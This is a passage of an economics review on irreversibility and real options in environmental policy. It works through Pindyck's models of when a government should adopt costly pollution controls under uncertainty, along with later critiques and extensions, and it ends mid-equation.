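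Their simulations compare societies that expect no news with societies that expect news strong enough to shift even odds to 70–30. With γ at 0.5, expecting this news lowers today's consumption from 10 to 4 when clean-up is possible and to less than 2 when it is not. With γ at 1, learning has no effect until the limit on clean-up starts to bind, after which it favours caution. With γ at 2, learning raises consumption when clean-up is possible. When clean-up is impossible, the two effects conflict, and a small improvement in information can lower consumption at one level of learning and raise it at another.

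Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" because of these other effects. Charles Kolstad, and separately Alistair and David Ulph, had already found that the irreversibility effect can fail in models of climate policy.

### How far the exceptions reach

Narain and colleagues think economists have made too much of the exceptions. They argue, among other things, that the conditions in this literature are sufficient but not necessary, so a problem that fails them may still show the irreversibility effect. They showed this for Freixas and Laffont by changing part of the wave so that the effect returned although the condition still failed. They make the same objection to Gollier and colleagues, but it is only partly right there. The theorem implies that better information never reduces pollution when γ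 is constant and above 1 and clean-up has no limit. Once the limit binds, the objection is fair, and the simulation with γ at 2 contains an example.

In Epstein's model of the firm, Narain and colleagues define the most flexible stock of machines as the one that gives the firm the widest range of possible output. When workers cannot easily replace machines, that is a large stock, so a firm that orders more machines because it expects new information is keeping its options open. This definition is reasonable, but it means that flexibility does not always require restraint, so a regulator who accepts it still has to work out whether keeping options open means doing more or less.

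Narain and colleagues accept that the savings problem is a real exception, but they attribute it to the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is people's willingness to accept less consumption in one period for more in another, rather than to risk aversion. In the usual utility functions, γ determines both, so they ran simulations with preferences that separate the two. Learning reduced savings only when the elasticity was below 1, and it could do so whether risk aversion was high or low.

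Narain and colleagues regard a low elasticity as a special case, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up discounted benefits regardless of how evenly they are distributed over time. This is a good defence for a single dam or wetland, which has a tiny effect on national income. It is less convincing for a policy large enough to change how much a whole society can consume, and they offer no estimates to show that low elasticities are rare. Their paper *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005) gives a more useful criterion: the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

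### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

All these results assume that news arrives at the same rate whatever the decision-maker does. In 1984 Freeman, and separately J. R. Miller and F. Lad, pointed out that this is often untrue. An oil company may have to drill in a wilderness to find out whether there is oil beneath it. In that case a small irreversible step can be worth taking because of what the planner will learn from it.

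Suppose that a wilderness will be worth 60 if preserved. If developed, it will be worth 100 if there is oil and 10 if there is not, with equal odds. Development is worth 55 on average, so a planner with no way of learning whether there is oil should preserve the land. If geologists will find out from existing data while the planner waits, waiting is worth 80, the average of 100 and 60, and the planner should leave all of the land intact for now.

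But suppose the planner can find out whether there is oil only by drilling a test well, which permanently uses up 5 percent of the land. The planner then develops the rest and gets 100 if there is oil, or preserves it and gets 57.5 if there is none. Before drilling costs, the test is worth 78.75 on average, compared with 60 for leaving the land alone, so the same uncertainty now favours an immediate irreversible step.

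In this example, the test is worthwhile as long as it uses less than 80 percent of the land. Freeman assumed that any development, however slight, would reveal everything, which makes the case for a first step as strong as possible. Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1985 that the result depends on how much the planner learns from each additional amount of development, and that an intermediate amount may be best.

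They also doubted that learning by doing is typical of environmental decisions. Drilling reveals the economic benefits of development, but planners usually need to know its environmental cost, which they can study without developing anything, as with the plants in the valley. The point is fair for habitats but weaker for a new product whose side effects appear only in use, a possibility that the economist Joshua Gans has since modelled for artificial intelligence.

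Graham-Tomasi thinks that people will often learn more by conserving a resource than by using it up, which would reinforce the irreversibility effect. With sulphur dioxide, a regulator could learn either by controlling emissions or by letting them continue. Installing scrubbers at a few power plants would show what they cost to run but would require some sunk investment, while continued emissions would reveal more about the damage to lakes but also add to it.

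## A two-date model with sunk policy costs and lasting damage

Pindyck built a two-date model to weigh sunk policy costs against lasting damage. It circulated in 2001, was published in 2002, and is simple enough to work through by hand. In the model, information about the damage arrives whether or not the policy is in place, so the government learns by waiting.

### Ending emissions now or in ten years

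An industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant every year. The government can end these emissions permanently today, or it can wait ten years and then make a final decision. Ending them costs $2 billion at either date, and society cannot recover the money.

The emissions add to a stock M, and a share δ of the stock decays each year. With annual emissions E, the stock changes at the rate

dM/dt = E − δM.

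Each ton in the stock does θ dollars of harm a year. Today θ is $20. In ten years it will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal odds, so its expected value stays at $20. The decay rate is 2 percent and the discount rate, r, is 4 percent.

A ton emitted today does less harm each year as it decays, and discounting reduces the present value of that harm further. Over its whole life the ton does harm worth θ/(r + δ), or 20/0.06, which is about $333. One year's emissions therefore do $100 million of harm, and emissions that continue forever do

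Eθ/[r(r + δ)] = $2.5 billion.

Under the net present value rule, the government should act now, because it would spend $2 billion to prevent $2.5 billion of harm, a gain of $0.5 billion.

The same formula shows that a government that has waited will act only if the harm turns out to be more than $16 a ton. If the harm is $30 a ton, ending emissions is worth $3.75 billion at that date, so the government acts. If the harm is $10, ending them is worth only $1.25 billion, so it leaves the industry alone.

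### What waiting saves and what it costs

A government that acts now pays $2 billion for certain. One that waits has an even chance of paying $2 billion in ten years, when each dollar has a present value of 67 cents. Its expected cost is $0.670 billion, so waiting saves $1.330 billion. Pindyck calls this saving the opportunity cost of acting now. If K is the cost of the policy and T the length of the delay, then

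opportunity cost = K(1 − ½e^(−rT)) = $1.330 billion.

But waiting also means more pollution. Ten more years of emissions do $0.824 billion of harm. There is also an even chance that the harm per ton will prove low and the emissions will then continue forever, which adds $0.419 billion in present value. Acting now prevents both, and Pindyck calls the sum the opportunity benefit. Writing θ₀ for today's harm per ton and θ_L for the low future value,

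opportunity benefit = (Eθ₀/[r(r + δ)])(1 − e^(−rT)) + ½(Eθ_L/[r(r + δ)])e^(−rT) = $1.243 billion.

The opportunity cost is larger by $0.087 billion, so the government should wait, although the policy passes the ordinary test by half a billion dollars.

About a quarter of the $0.824 billion is damage that occurs during the ten years of delay. The rest is lasting damage, which comes later from the 2.7 million tons of those emissions still in the environment at the second date. The government cannot remove them by acting then.

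Traeger's rule from the valley example gives the same answer. Committing today to act in ten years, whatever the news, is worth $0.335 billion, which is the simple option value. Learning adds a quasi-option value of $0.251 billion. The total is $0.587 billion, more than the net present value of $0.5 billion. Postponing without learning would lose $0.165 billion, so waiting is better here only because the government expects news.

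The result changes if the pollutant lasts longer. At a decay rate of 1 percent, each ton does $400 of harm over its life instead of $333. The opportunity cost is still $1.330 billion, but the opportunity benefit rises to $1.492 billion, so acting now is better by $0.162 billion. The two choices are equally good at a decay rate of about 1.6 percent. The slower decay also raises the net present value of acting now from $0.5 billion to $1 billion. This increase is the basis for an objection that lasting damage creates no option value in this model.

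### The good news principle

Suppose the decay rate is 2 percent again, but the future harm will be either nothing or $40 a ton. The average is still $20, and the net present value is still $0.5 billion. The opportunity cost is also unchanged, because the government still has an even chance of never needing to spend the money. But if the pollutant proves harmless, continued emissions do no damage, so the opportunity benefit no longer includes the $0.419 billion. Waiting is therefore better by $0.506 billion, and even at a decay rate of 1 percent it is better by $0.341 billion.

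A worse worst case strengthens the argument for waiting because, if the harm proves high, emissions stop from the second date onward whether the government acted at once or waited. The benefits after that date, however large, are the same on both paths, apart from the damage from pollution left over from the delay. If the harm proves low, only a government that acted early has spent $2 billion on a policy that is worth $1.25 billion at the second date, or nothing if the pollutant is harmless.

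Pindyck calls this the "good news principle". As long as the average stays the same, only the low-harm outcome affects the value of waiting. That outcome is good for society, but it means the money spent on the policy was wasted.

Pindyck adapted the idea from Ben Bernanke, who tried to explain why business investment falls sharply in recessions in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). Under Bernanke's rule, a firm should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In Pindyck's example, delay without learning costs $0.165 billion. A mistake has a probability of one half and a size of $0.75 billion, so the expected loss is $0.251 billion after discounting. Since this is more than the cost of delay, Bernanke's rule also implies that the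 government should wait.

Low profits are the outcome that matters for a firm, so Bernanke called his version the bad news principle. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, shows that it also holds when profits rise and fall over many periods. A firm that waits for better news gives up the profits it would have made in the meantime but lowers the present value of its investment cost. It receives the profits that follow the better news whether or not it waits. A regulation that reduces only very high profits can therefore make a project less valuable without changing when a firm invests in it.

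The severe outcome still matters to policy, because the principle applies only when the average harm is fixed. Suppose the future harm is either $10 or $60 a ton, so the average rises to $35. The pollution left over from ten years of delay would then do much more damage on average, and acting now would be better than waiting by about $0.37 billion. Similarly, Pindyck noted in 2006 that the chance of a catastrophe usually raises the expected benefit of reducing pollution, and he warned against confusing this with the effect of uncertainty alone.

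In the same paper he described a case in which bad news does matter. Future concentrations of a long-lived pollutant are uncertain, and damage to health rises more than proportionally with concentration. An unexpectedly high concentration then adds more harm than an unexpectedly low one prevents, and the government cannot quickly bring the concentration down, so it should set a stricter limit from the start. The two-date model has no such effect because harm is proportional to the stock. If the harm per ton turns out higher than average, the leftover pollution does more damage, but an equally likely low value reduces the damage by the same amount.

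### A policy that the government can partly undo

In the model so far, society loses the whole $2 billion if the policy proves unnecessary. Pindyck next lets a government that adopted the policy at the first date reverse it at the second and recover a share φ of its cost, for example because utilities can stop paying extra for low-sulphur coal.

Reversing the policy lets the industry pollute again. If the harm proves to be $10 a ton, the renewed emissions do $1.25 billion of damage, so the government reverses the policy only if it can recover more than that, or more than 62.5 percent of the $2 billion. Below that share, the right to reverse is worthless and the earlier results still hold.

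If the government can recover 90 percent of the policy cost, it gets back $1.8 billion and accepts $1.25 billion of damage, a gain of $0.55 billion at the second date. An even chance of this gain is worth $0.184 billion today. Acting now is then worth $0.684 billion and waiting is worth $0.587 billion, so acting now is better by $0.098 billion.

Pindyck reaches the same figure by recalculating the opportunity cost and the opportunity benefit. The opportunity cost falls by $0.60 billion to $0.726 billion, because a mistaken policy now wastes much less money. The opportunity benefit also falls by $0.42 billion to $0.824 billion, because emissions will resume after good news whatever the government chooses today.

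| Decay rate | Possible future harm per ton | Recoverable share of cost | Opportunity cost ($ billion) | Opportunity benefit ($ billion) | Better choice and its advantage ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | None | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, 0.087 |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | None | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now, 0.162 |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | None | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, 0.506 |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | None | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait, 0.341 |
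| 2% | $10 or $30 | 90% | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now, 0.098 |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | 10% | 1.263 | 0.824 | Wait, 0.438 |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | 90% | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now, 0.098 |

A government can therefore adopt a policy sooner if the policy is cheaper to undo. With these numbers, however, acting now is better than waiting only if the government can recover at least about 75.4 percent of the cost. If it can recover between 62.5 and 75.4 percent, a government that had acted early would reverse the policy after good news, but it would still have done better to wait.

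At 90 percent, acting now has the same advantage whether the two possible future harms are $10 and $30 or $0 and $40. Greater uncertainty still raises the value of avoiding an unnecessary policy, but it raises the value of the right to reverse a policy by the same amount.

Firms that expect a reversal may delay some investment until they know whether the policy will last. Pindyck points out that this increases the recoverable share. The delay might also make emissions fall more slowly, which would reduce the benefit of acting early. His calculation leaves out this effect because he assumes that emissions drop to zero as soon as the policy begins.

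He doubts that environmental policies are often this easy to reverse, and cites the American Clean Air Act as one that is not. Part of the difficulty is political. Zhao's *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation* (2000) isolates the effect of this difficulty by studying a pollutant that does no lasting damage, so that only the policy is hard to reverse. A regulator who expects to be unable to loosen an emission standard later should tighten it less, and less still when uncertainty is greater. If loosening and tightening are equally costly, uncertainty can push the standard in either direction.

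Even a ban that a regulator can lift involves adjustment costs. *Regulatory Actions under Adjustment Costs and the Resolution of Scientific Uncertainty* (Hennessy and Moschini, 2006) models food regulators who decide at three dates while evidence about a possible danger accumulates. In the model, adjustment costs make an early ban less attractive and lead regulators to keep earlier decisions when new evidence is inconclusive.

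### Partial cuts in emissions

A government can also reduce its possible regret by cutting only some of its emissions. In the basic model this never helps, because every ton costs the same to eliminate and does the same harm. Pindyck therefore considers a policy whose cost rises more than proportionally with the size of the cut. Permanently reducing annual emissions by one ton costs about $4,000 at first and more as the cut grows, and ending all emissions costs $3 billion.

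A government that acts now should cut 108,333 tons a year, for a net gain of $0.234 billion. One that waits should cut 212,500 tons if the harm proves high and 4,167 if it proves low. Waiting is better by $0.068 billion. If the first tons cost only $1,000 each to cut, larger cuts are worthwhile in every case, and acting now is better by $0.076 billion.

Pindyck also reports that waiting is better by $0.504 billion when the future harm is $0 or $40 and the first tons cost $4,000. That figure is too high because, in his calculation, a government that learns the pollutant is harmless lets emissions rise to 400,000 tons, above their original level, and the increase enters the cost formula as a saving. If the government instead makes no cut in that case, waiting is better by about $0.44 billion.

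In this version the government still has to make its whole cut at one date. Suppose instead that it could cut some now and more later, and that the cost of each additional ton depended only on how much it had already cut. With a future harm of $10 or $30, the best plan would be to cut about 56,000 tons now and raise the total to 212,500 if the harm proved high. This plan is worth about $0.344 billion, compared with $0.303 billion for waiting and $0.235 billion for making the whole cut now. Waiting is therefore best in Pindyck's example partly because he assumes that the government can act only once. He defends that assumption by arguing that each change of policy has large political costs. If those costs exceeded about $0.04 billion in this example, waiting would again be the best choice.

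### What two dates and two outcomes leave out

Pindyck chose the ten-year delay arbitrarily, and the result is sensitive to it. If the news took five years to arrive, waiting would be better by $0.216 billion. If it took twenty, acting now would be better by $0.107 billion. The two choices are equally good at a delay of 14 years.

The model also assumes that the news is conclusive, which is a strong assumption for ten years of research. At the second date, the government should act unless the probability of high harm has fallen below 30 percent. News that could only move even odds to 65–35 would therefore be worthless. Waiting would be the better choice only if the news could move even odds to at least about 90–10.

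In practice, evidence usually accumulates gradually. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government that sees the cost of pollution rise and fall from day to day but does not know whether the underlying trend is upward. The government keeps updating its belief and acts once it is confident enough that the trend is upward. The confidence it needs increases over time, so a government that has already learned a good deal should demand stronger evidence than one at the start.

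This model separates day-to-day fluctuations in costs from uncertainty about their trend, which the two-date model combines in a single range of outcomes. Larger fluctuations lead the government to act later on average, as in other real-options models. A larger difference between the possible trends leads it to act earlier, because the difference is easier to detect and a strong upward trend makes delay more expensive. So the effect of widening the range from $10–$30 to $0–$40 may not carry over to problems in which the government is unsure of the trend in costs.

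The constant decay rate is another simplification, because a lake or forest may lose its ability to recover once pollution passes a certain level. *Optimal behavior under irreversibility risk and distance to the irreversibility thresholds* (Boucekkine, Ruan and Zou, 2024) models a decay rate that falls to zero above such a level and can also drop to zero suddenly at random. When pollution is already close to the critical level, the best policy allows more pollution with the risk of a random drop than without it.

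A real government can adopt a policy at any time, and Pindyck's 2002 article also includes a continuous-time version of the model that allows this. Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, reported an error in the published formulas for that version and solved the problem numerically. The two-date results do not depend on those formulas.

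## The adoption threshold when a policy can start at any time

In a 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000, Pindyck derived an adoption threshold for a government that can end emissions at any time. The government should act at once when the harm per ton reaches the threshold and wait while it is lower.

The figures are the same as in the two-date example: emissions E of 300,000 tons a year, a decay rate δ of 2 percent, a discount rate r of 4 percent, a sunk cost K of $2 billion, and a yearly harm θ of $20 a ton today.

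The difference is that θ now follows a geometric Brownian motion, a process financial economists often use for share prices. In every short interval, θ rises or falls by a random percentage that does not depend on its past movements. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of these percentage changes over a year. θ can never become negative, and its range of likely values widens further into the future. At a volatility of 20 percent, θ has about a two-in-three chance of being between $9 and $31 in ten years, which is close to the $10 or $30 in the two-date example.

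The government knows the current value of θ but not its future values, so waiting gives it new information without ever resolving the uncertainty. Pindyck defends this assumption by saying that for global warming, acid rain and the loss of species, there was little evidence that uncertainty was being resolved, as opposed to estimates continuing to change. In his 2001 paper, he also defends the annual standard deviation of 20 percent. It implies a standard deviation of 200 percent over a century, which he considered consistent with what people knew about the cost of climate change.

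### Value matching and smooth pasting

Ending emissions today prevents harm worth Eθ/[r(r + δ)] and costs K. Until it acts, the government holds an option to do so, with a value F that depends on θ. The option pays nothing while the government holds it, so its value has to grow at the discount rate on average. If θ has no trend, this requires

½σ²θ²F″ = rF.

The solution is F = Cθ^g, where C is a constant and g (unrelated to the g of the valley example) is

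g = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

The equation also has a solution with a negative exponent, but Pindyck discards it because it would make the option infinitely valuable when the pollutant is harmless. Two conditions determine the remaining unknowns, C and the threshold θ*.

- Value matching: at the threshold, the option is worth exactly what the government gains by using it, so Cθ*^g = Eθ*/[r(r + δ)] − K.
- Smooth pasting: at the threshold, a small rise in θ adds the same amount to both sides, so gCθ*^(g−1) = E/[r(r + δ)].

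Multiplying the second equation by θ* shows that the option is worth 1/g of the harm prevented. Substituting this into the first gives

θ* = [g/(g − 1)] × r(r + δ)K/E.

The last part of the formula is the threshold of the net present value rule, $16 a ton here. The factor in front, g/(g − 1), is the hurdle multiple. With 20 percent volatility and a 4 percent discount rate, 2r/σ² is 2, so g is 2 and the multiple is 2. The government should therefore wait until the harm reaches $32 a ton.

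Value matching is little more than an accounting condition. Smooth pasting is less obvious, and it selects the best threshold. If the government plans to act when θ first reaches some level h, a dollar received on that day is worth (20/h)^g dollars today on average, allowing for the chance that the day never comes. With g at 2, the plan is worth $0.5 billion if h is $20, which means acting now. It is worth $0.72 billion if h is $25, $0.78 billion at $32, $0.75 billion at $40 and $0.61 billion at $60. The value is highest at $32, the threshold that smooth pasting selects.

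At today's $20, adopting the policy now would gain $0.5 billion and the option is worth $0.78 billion, so the real-option value is $0.28 billion. At $32, the policy would prevent $4 billion of harm, twice its cost.

With these numbers, there is a 37.5 percent chance that θ never reaches $32 and the government waits forever. The average stays at $20 forever, but only because the harm becomes enormous on a few paths. On nearly all the others, it eventually shrinks to almost nothing. Waiting is attractive because a government that had acted early on one of those paths would have wasted its $2 billion.

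### What moves the threshold

| Volatility | Discount rate | g | Hurdle multiple | Net present value threshold | Adoption threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 | $16.00 | $32.00 |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.73 | $16.00 | $59.71 |
| 60% | 4% | 1.19 | 6.34 | $16.00 | $101.47 |
| 80% | 4% | 1.11 | 9.90 | $16.00 | $158.38 |
| 20% | 2% | 1.62 | 2.62 | $5.33 | $13.96 |
| 20% | 6% | 2.30 | 1.77 | $32.00 | $56.56 |
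| 20% | 8% | 2.56 | 1.64 | $53.33 | $87.48 |

As volatility increases, g falls towards 1 and the multiple rises without limit. A more volatile θ will reach a given level sooner if it reaches it at all, so a higher threshold does not necessarily mean that the government acts later. But the chance that the government ever acts falls from 62.5 percent to about 33 percent as volatility rises from 20 to 40 percent.

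A higher discount rate has two opposing effects on the adoption threshold. It lowers the hurdle multiple, because a government that discounts heavily puts less value on news that comes later. It also raises the net present value threshold, because lasting harm counts for less. The second effect is larger in all of these cases, so the adoption threshold rises.

Near the base case, adding one percentage point to the discount rate or ten to volatility raises the threshold by about a third. Pindyck nevertheless argues that volatility deserves more attention than it gets, because most cost-benefit analyses implicitly set it to zero and its plausible values cover a much wider range than the discount rates of about 2 to 5 percent that climate economists debate. The argument is sound, but a regulator would still have to estimate the volatility of something nobody can observe directly, such as the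 harm done by a ton of sulphur, which has no daily price as a share does.

The threshold also rises with the decay rate. It is $21.33 if the pollutant never decays, $26.67 at a decay rate of 1 percent and $32 at 2 percent. At half a percent, the estimate Pindyck cites for greenhouse gases, it would be $24. The hurdle multiple is still 2 in every case, because the decay rate does not appear in the formula for g. More durable pollution lowers the threshold only because each ton does more harm over its life, which the net present value rule already counts.

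The adoption threshold does not depend on how much pollution is already in the environment, because that pollution does the same harm whether or not the government acts. It does not depend on the level of emissions either, because Pindyck assumes that the cost of the policy is proportional to the tons eliminated.

If θ is expected to grow by 1 percent a year, the hurdle multiple rises to 2.46 but the threshold falls to about $24.60, because the net present value threshold is then only $10. Uncertainty accounts for only part of that multiple. Even a government that knew the growth rate for certain would wait until the harm reached $13.33, because it could put off paying while the harm was still small. In Traeger's terms, this part of the gain from waiting is simple option value.

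News can also arrive all at once. Suppose scientists have a 2 percent chance each year of showing that the pollutant is harmless, and θ otherwise drifts upward by 2 percent a year, so its average stays at $20. Then g falls to 1.73 and the threshold rises to about $38. The government waits longer because it may never have to pay, which is the good news principle again.

Framstad (2011), in *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, gave a complete proof of the solution behind the $32 result, in which harm is proportional to the stock. The same note shows that Pindyck's solution is wrong when θ is uncertain and harm rises with the square of the stock, because a coefficient that his method treats as constant changes with the stock. Pindyck had concluded from that solution that the hurdle multiple is the same whether or not harm rises faster than the stock, and this conclusion no longer has a proof. The numerical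 method of Balikcioglu and colleagues also covers the quadratic case.

### When the amount of pollution is uncertain

In a second version of the model, the government knows how harmful the pollutant is but cannot predict its future stock. Each year the stock M changes by E − δM plus a random amount with a standard deviation of σ million tons. Harm now has to rise faster than the stock, because otherwise the random gains and losses would cancel out on average and leave the decision unchanged. Pindyck sets the yearly harm at $0.002 billion times M², with M in millions of tons, and the cost of the policy at $4 billion. The threshold is the stock above which the government should adopt the policy.

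| Volatility (million tons a year) | Critical stock, no decay | Critical stock, 2% decay | Critical stock, 2% decay, Saphores's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | 10.67 | 10.67 |
| 0.3 | 5.48 | 11.08 | 11.08 |
| 1 | 6.74 | 13.05 | 13.04 |
| 2 | 9.59 | 16.47 | 15.66 |
| 4 | 16.21 | 25.75 | 18.50 |

The first row and the last column come from Saphores (2002), *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. With no decay and no uncertainty, a government that is free to choose its date does better to wait until the stock reaches 5.33 million tons, because most of the harm comes later, when the stock is larger. Pindyck wrote that in this case the government should act whatever the stock. That is correct if it must act now or never, because ending emissions would prevent at least $5.6 billion of harm for $4 billion. A volatility of 1 raises the critical stock by about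 a quarter from 5.33 million tons, much less than the doubling when the harm is uncertain.

A volatility of 1 also allows for a lot of uncertainty. It means that the stock typically rises or falls by a million tons a year for no known reason, over three times what the industry emits. With shocks that large, Pindyck's equations sometimes produce a negative stock of pollution. Saphores ruled out negative stocks and found almost the same critical stocks at low volatility but much lower ones at high volatility. With this restriction, the critical stock never exceeds 21.33 million tons, however high the volatility, while Pindyck's keeps rising.

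Saphores's other result contradicts Pindyck more directly. If the random changes are proportional to the stock, greater uncertainty can raise or lower the critical stock at first, but enough uncertainty reduces it to zero, so the government should act immediately. By Saphores's formula, this happens in Pindyck's example with 2 percent decay when the standard deviation reaches about 21 percent of the stock a year. Harm depends on the square of the stock, and larger stocks have larger shocks, so greater volatility raises the average harm from emissions. At 21 percent, the harm prevented covers the $4 billion even if the environment is clean today, so acting would also pass the net present value rule.

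Pindyck had remarked in a footnote that his basic results would survive this change, but they do not at high volatility. He gave a better defence in 2001, arguing that unexplained changes in the stock come mostly from misjudged emissions and so should not grow with the stock. Saphores was thinking of evidence that rainfall and storms may become more variable as greenhouse gases accumulate. That evidence concerns the damage from a given concentration more than the concentration itself, so Pindyck seems to have the stronger case on the physical question. Even so, whether uncertainty delays action here depends on whether random changes in the stock grow with its size.

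### Committing a path and committing a moment

In all of Pindyck's own versions of the model, more uncertainty raises the threshold. He explains that adopting the policy and waiting may both be irreversible, but adopting is a much larger step. It commits society to the entire sunk cost and to a new path of emissions for the whole future, whereas waiting for a short interval adds only that interval's emissions.

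In the base case, at $20 a ton, one more year of emissions does $100 million of harm over the life of the pollutant, while postponing a $2 billion payment for a year saves $80 million in interest. Delay therefore costs the government a net $20 million a year, but it preserves the chance of never spending the $2 billion. If θ could not change, delay would not have this benefit, and the government should act as soon as a year's harm exceeded a year's interest, which happens at $16. At the $32 threshold, a year's emissions do $160 million of harm, so the chance of avoiding the expense is worth a net $80 million a year to a government about to act.

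This contrast depends on damage building up smoothly. If a lake or a forest can cross a point of no return, even a short delay may also lock in an outcome. *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy Under Partial Information* (Garcia, 2024) reports that such tipping points lower the value of delay in a 2016 model by Sims and Finnoff, because a policy that would have worked earlier no longer does.

The contrast also depends on a policy that nobody can repeal, and Pindyck concedes that complete irreversibility "may be extreme". Suppose instead that the government can repeal the policy at any time and recover part of the $2 billion. Emissions then resume, and the government can end them again later by paying the full cost once more. With 20 percent volatility, the same two conditions, applied both to adoption and to repeal, give these thresholds:

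| Share of cost recovered on repeal | Adopt when harm reaches | Repeal when harm falls to |
|---|---|---|
| None | $32.00 | Never |
| 50% | $30.30 | $4.50 |
| 75% | $27.50 | $7.40 |
| 90% | $24.30 | $9.90 |
| 99% | $19.50 | $13.10 |
| 100% | $16.00 | $16.00 |

If the government can recover the whole cost of a policy, adopting it commits the government only for a moment, just as inaction does. The hurdle multiple is then 1 at any volatility, even though the pollution still lasts for decades. But the threshold falls slowly as the recoverable share rises. A government that can recover half its costs should wait almost as long as one that can recover nothing, and a loss of just 1 percent keeps the threshold more than a fifth above $16. So Pindyck's assumption is extreme, but it does not distort the answer much for a policy that consists mostly of scrubbers and new machinery. It matters more for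 a policy whose cost is mainly a running expense that ends on repeal.

### Cutting emissions a little at a time

Being able to cut emissions in small steps might weaken the government's case for waiting. Pindyck models this by letting the government reduce emissions by any amount at any time, but never raise them again. Permanently eliminating the first ton costs $5,000, and the last costs about $8,300. Ending all emissions costs just under $2 billion.

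Each ton then has its own threshold, equal to the net present value threshold for that ton times the same hurdle multiple, g/(g − 1). Even a small cut is permanent, because it lowers emissions in every later year. With 20 percent volatility and no trend in θ, the government should start cutting when the harm reaches $24 a ton and eliminate the last ton at about $40. If it had only one opportunity to act, it should end all emissions at about $32, so gradual cuts start earlier and finish later than a single cut would.

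The difference also appears when uncertainty is low. At a volatility of 4.5 percent, a government with a single opportunity waits until the harm is $17 and then cuts emissions by about 189,000 tons. A government that can proceed gradually starts cutting at about $14, but has cut only about 95,000 tons by the time the harm reaches $17. The government with a single opportunity waits longer because a small early cut would use it up.

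Pindyck also simulated gradual cuts 10,000 times at each of several volatilities, with the harm expected to grow by 1 percent a year. With no uncertainty, the government immediately reduced emissions from 300,000 tons to about 70,000, then gradually cut them to zero as the harm grew. With more uncertainty, it allowed higher emissions at the start, and average emissions after twenty years were also higher. The time needed to reach zero varied widely because in some runs the harm took a very long time to grow enough to justify eliminating the last tons.

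### When the government cannot see the state of the environment

Even with gradual cuts, Pindyck's model assumes that the government knows exactly how much pollution there is and how much harm it does today. Garcia instead models a stock of natural capital, such as forests or fisheries, that declines on average and that the government can measure only imperfectly. Less accurate measurements lower the threshold for acting. Greater volatility usually raises the threshold when the government can see the stock, but can lower it when measurements are poor, because it also makes the true state harder to infer.

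This reason to act early under uncertainty may not carry over to Pindyck's problem, because Garcia's policy freezes natural capital at its current level. Society benefits only from that moment, and the size of the benefit depends on how much natural capital is left. The government therefore waits until the stock is unusually high and rises above the threshold, much as an investor waits for a high price before selling. Deciding when to stop a pollutant is nearly the reverse, because bad news is the reason to act. Garcia's result does establish that measurement error and volatility are separate kinds of uncertainty and can push the date of action in opposite directions, as volatility and uncertainty about the trend do in the model of Basei and colleagues.

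## Which irreversibility prevails in models of climate policy

In Pindyck's model, the pollutant's decay rate does not affect the hurdle multiple. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, object that this biases the comparison, because the model gives an option value to the sunk cost of the policy but none to lasting damage. Other climate economists defined irreversibility differently, and their answers depend heavily on the definition.

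### Four meanings of irreversibility

Environmental irreversibility means that society cannot later undo pollution or the damage it causes. Policy irreversibility means that society cannot recover what it spent on preventing pollution. Pommeret and Prieur found two versions of each in the climate literature.

In one version of environmental irreversibility, the stock of pollution decays slowly or not at all. In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, Fisher (2000) thought that economists had underestimated this for carbon dioxide. Early versions of DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and the climate, described the decay with a single equation, which implied that the atmospheric concentration would return to its 1990s level within a few hundred years. Fisher cites a calculation by natural scientists that put the concentration after a thousand years at well over twice that level,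 because surface water mixes very slowly with the deep ocean. Nordhaus later used three equations to represent this mixing.

The other version is a floor on emissions. Emissions cannot fall below zero, so the stock can fall only as fast as natural processes remove it.

Charles Kolstad defined policy irreversibility by the durability of abatement equipment, which reduces emissions. The slower it wears out, the longer society is stuck with it. In *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, Narain and Fisher (2000) consider this a poor definition because a durable machine may be cheap to convert to another use. Pommeret and Prieur instead question Kolstad's assumption that the equipment puts a ceiling on later emissions, since real firms with such equipment could still emit more by producing more.

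Pindyck, Fisher and Narain instead treat abatement spending as irreversible when the equipment can't be converted back into money or other useful capital. The two definitions can give opposite results. In Fisher and Narain (2002), *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, society should invest less in abatement equipment now if the equipment is harder to convert, but more if it lasts longer, because durability makes it worth more.

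### When lasting damage has an option value

A floor on emissions matters only if society might later want to go below it. Suppose society can emit carbon in two periods and none of it decays. In the first period, the first ton emitted is worth $200, and each further billion tons lowers the value of a ton by $2. In the second period, every ton is worth $100. One more ton in the final stock causes either $1 or $2.50 of harm for every billion tons already there, with equal odds. Society may learn which figure is correct before the second period.

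If the harm is low, society will want to emit a total of 100 billion tons, the level at which one more ton does $100 of harm. If the harm is high, it will want to emit only 40 billion. A society that emitted 30 billion tons in the first period can reach either total by emitting 70 or 10 billion more, so it loses nothing by being unable to remove carbon. A society that emitted 50 billion tons will be unable to remove the 10 billion it no longer wants if the harm is high.

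Without the prospect of news, society should emit 50 billion tons in the first period, the point at which a ton today is worth the same $100 as a ton later. With news on the way, an extra ton today has an even chance of replacing a later ton worth $100 and an even chance of adding to a stock that is already too large. If x is first-period emissions in billions of tons, society should now emit until

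200 − 2x = ½ × 100 + ½ × 2.5x,

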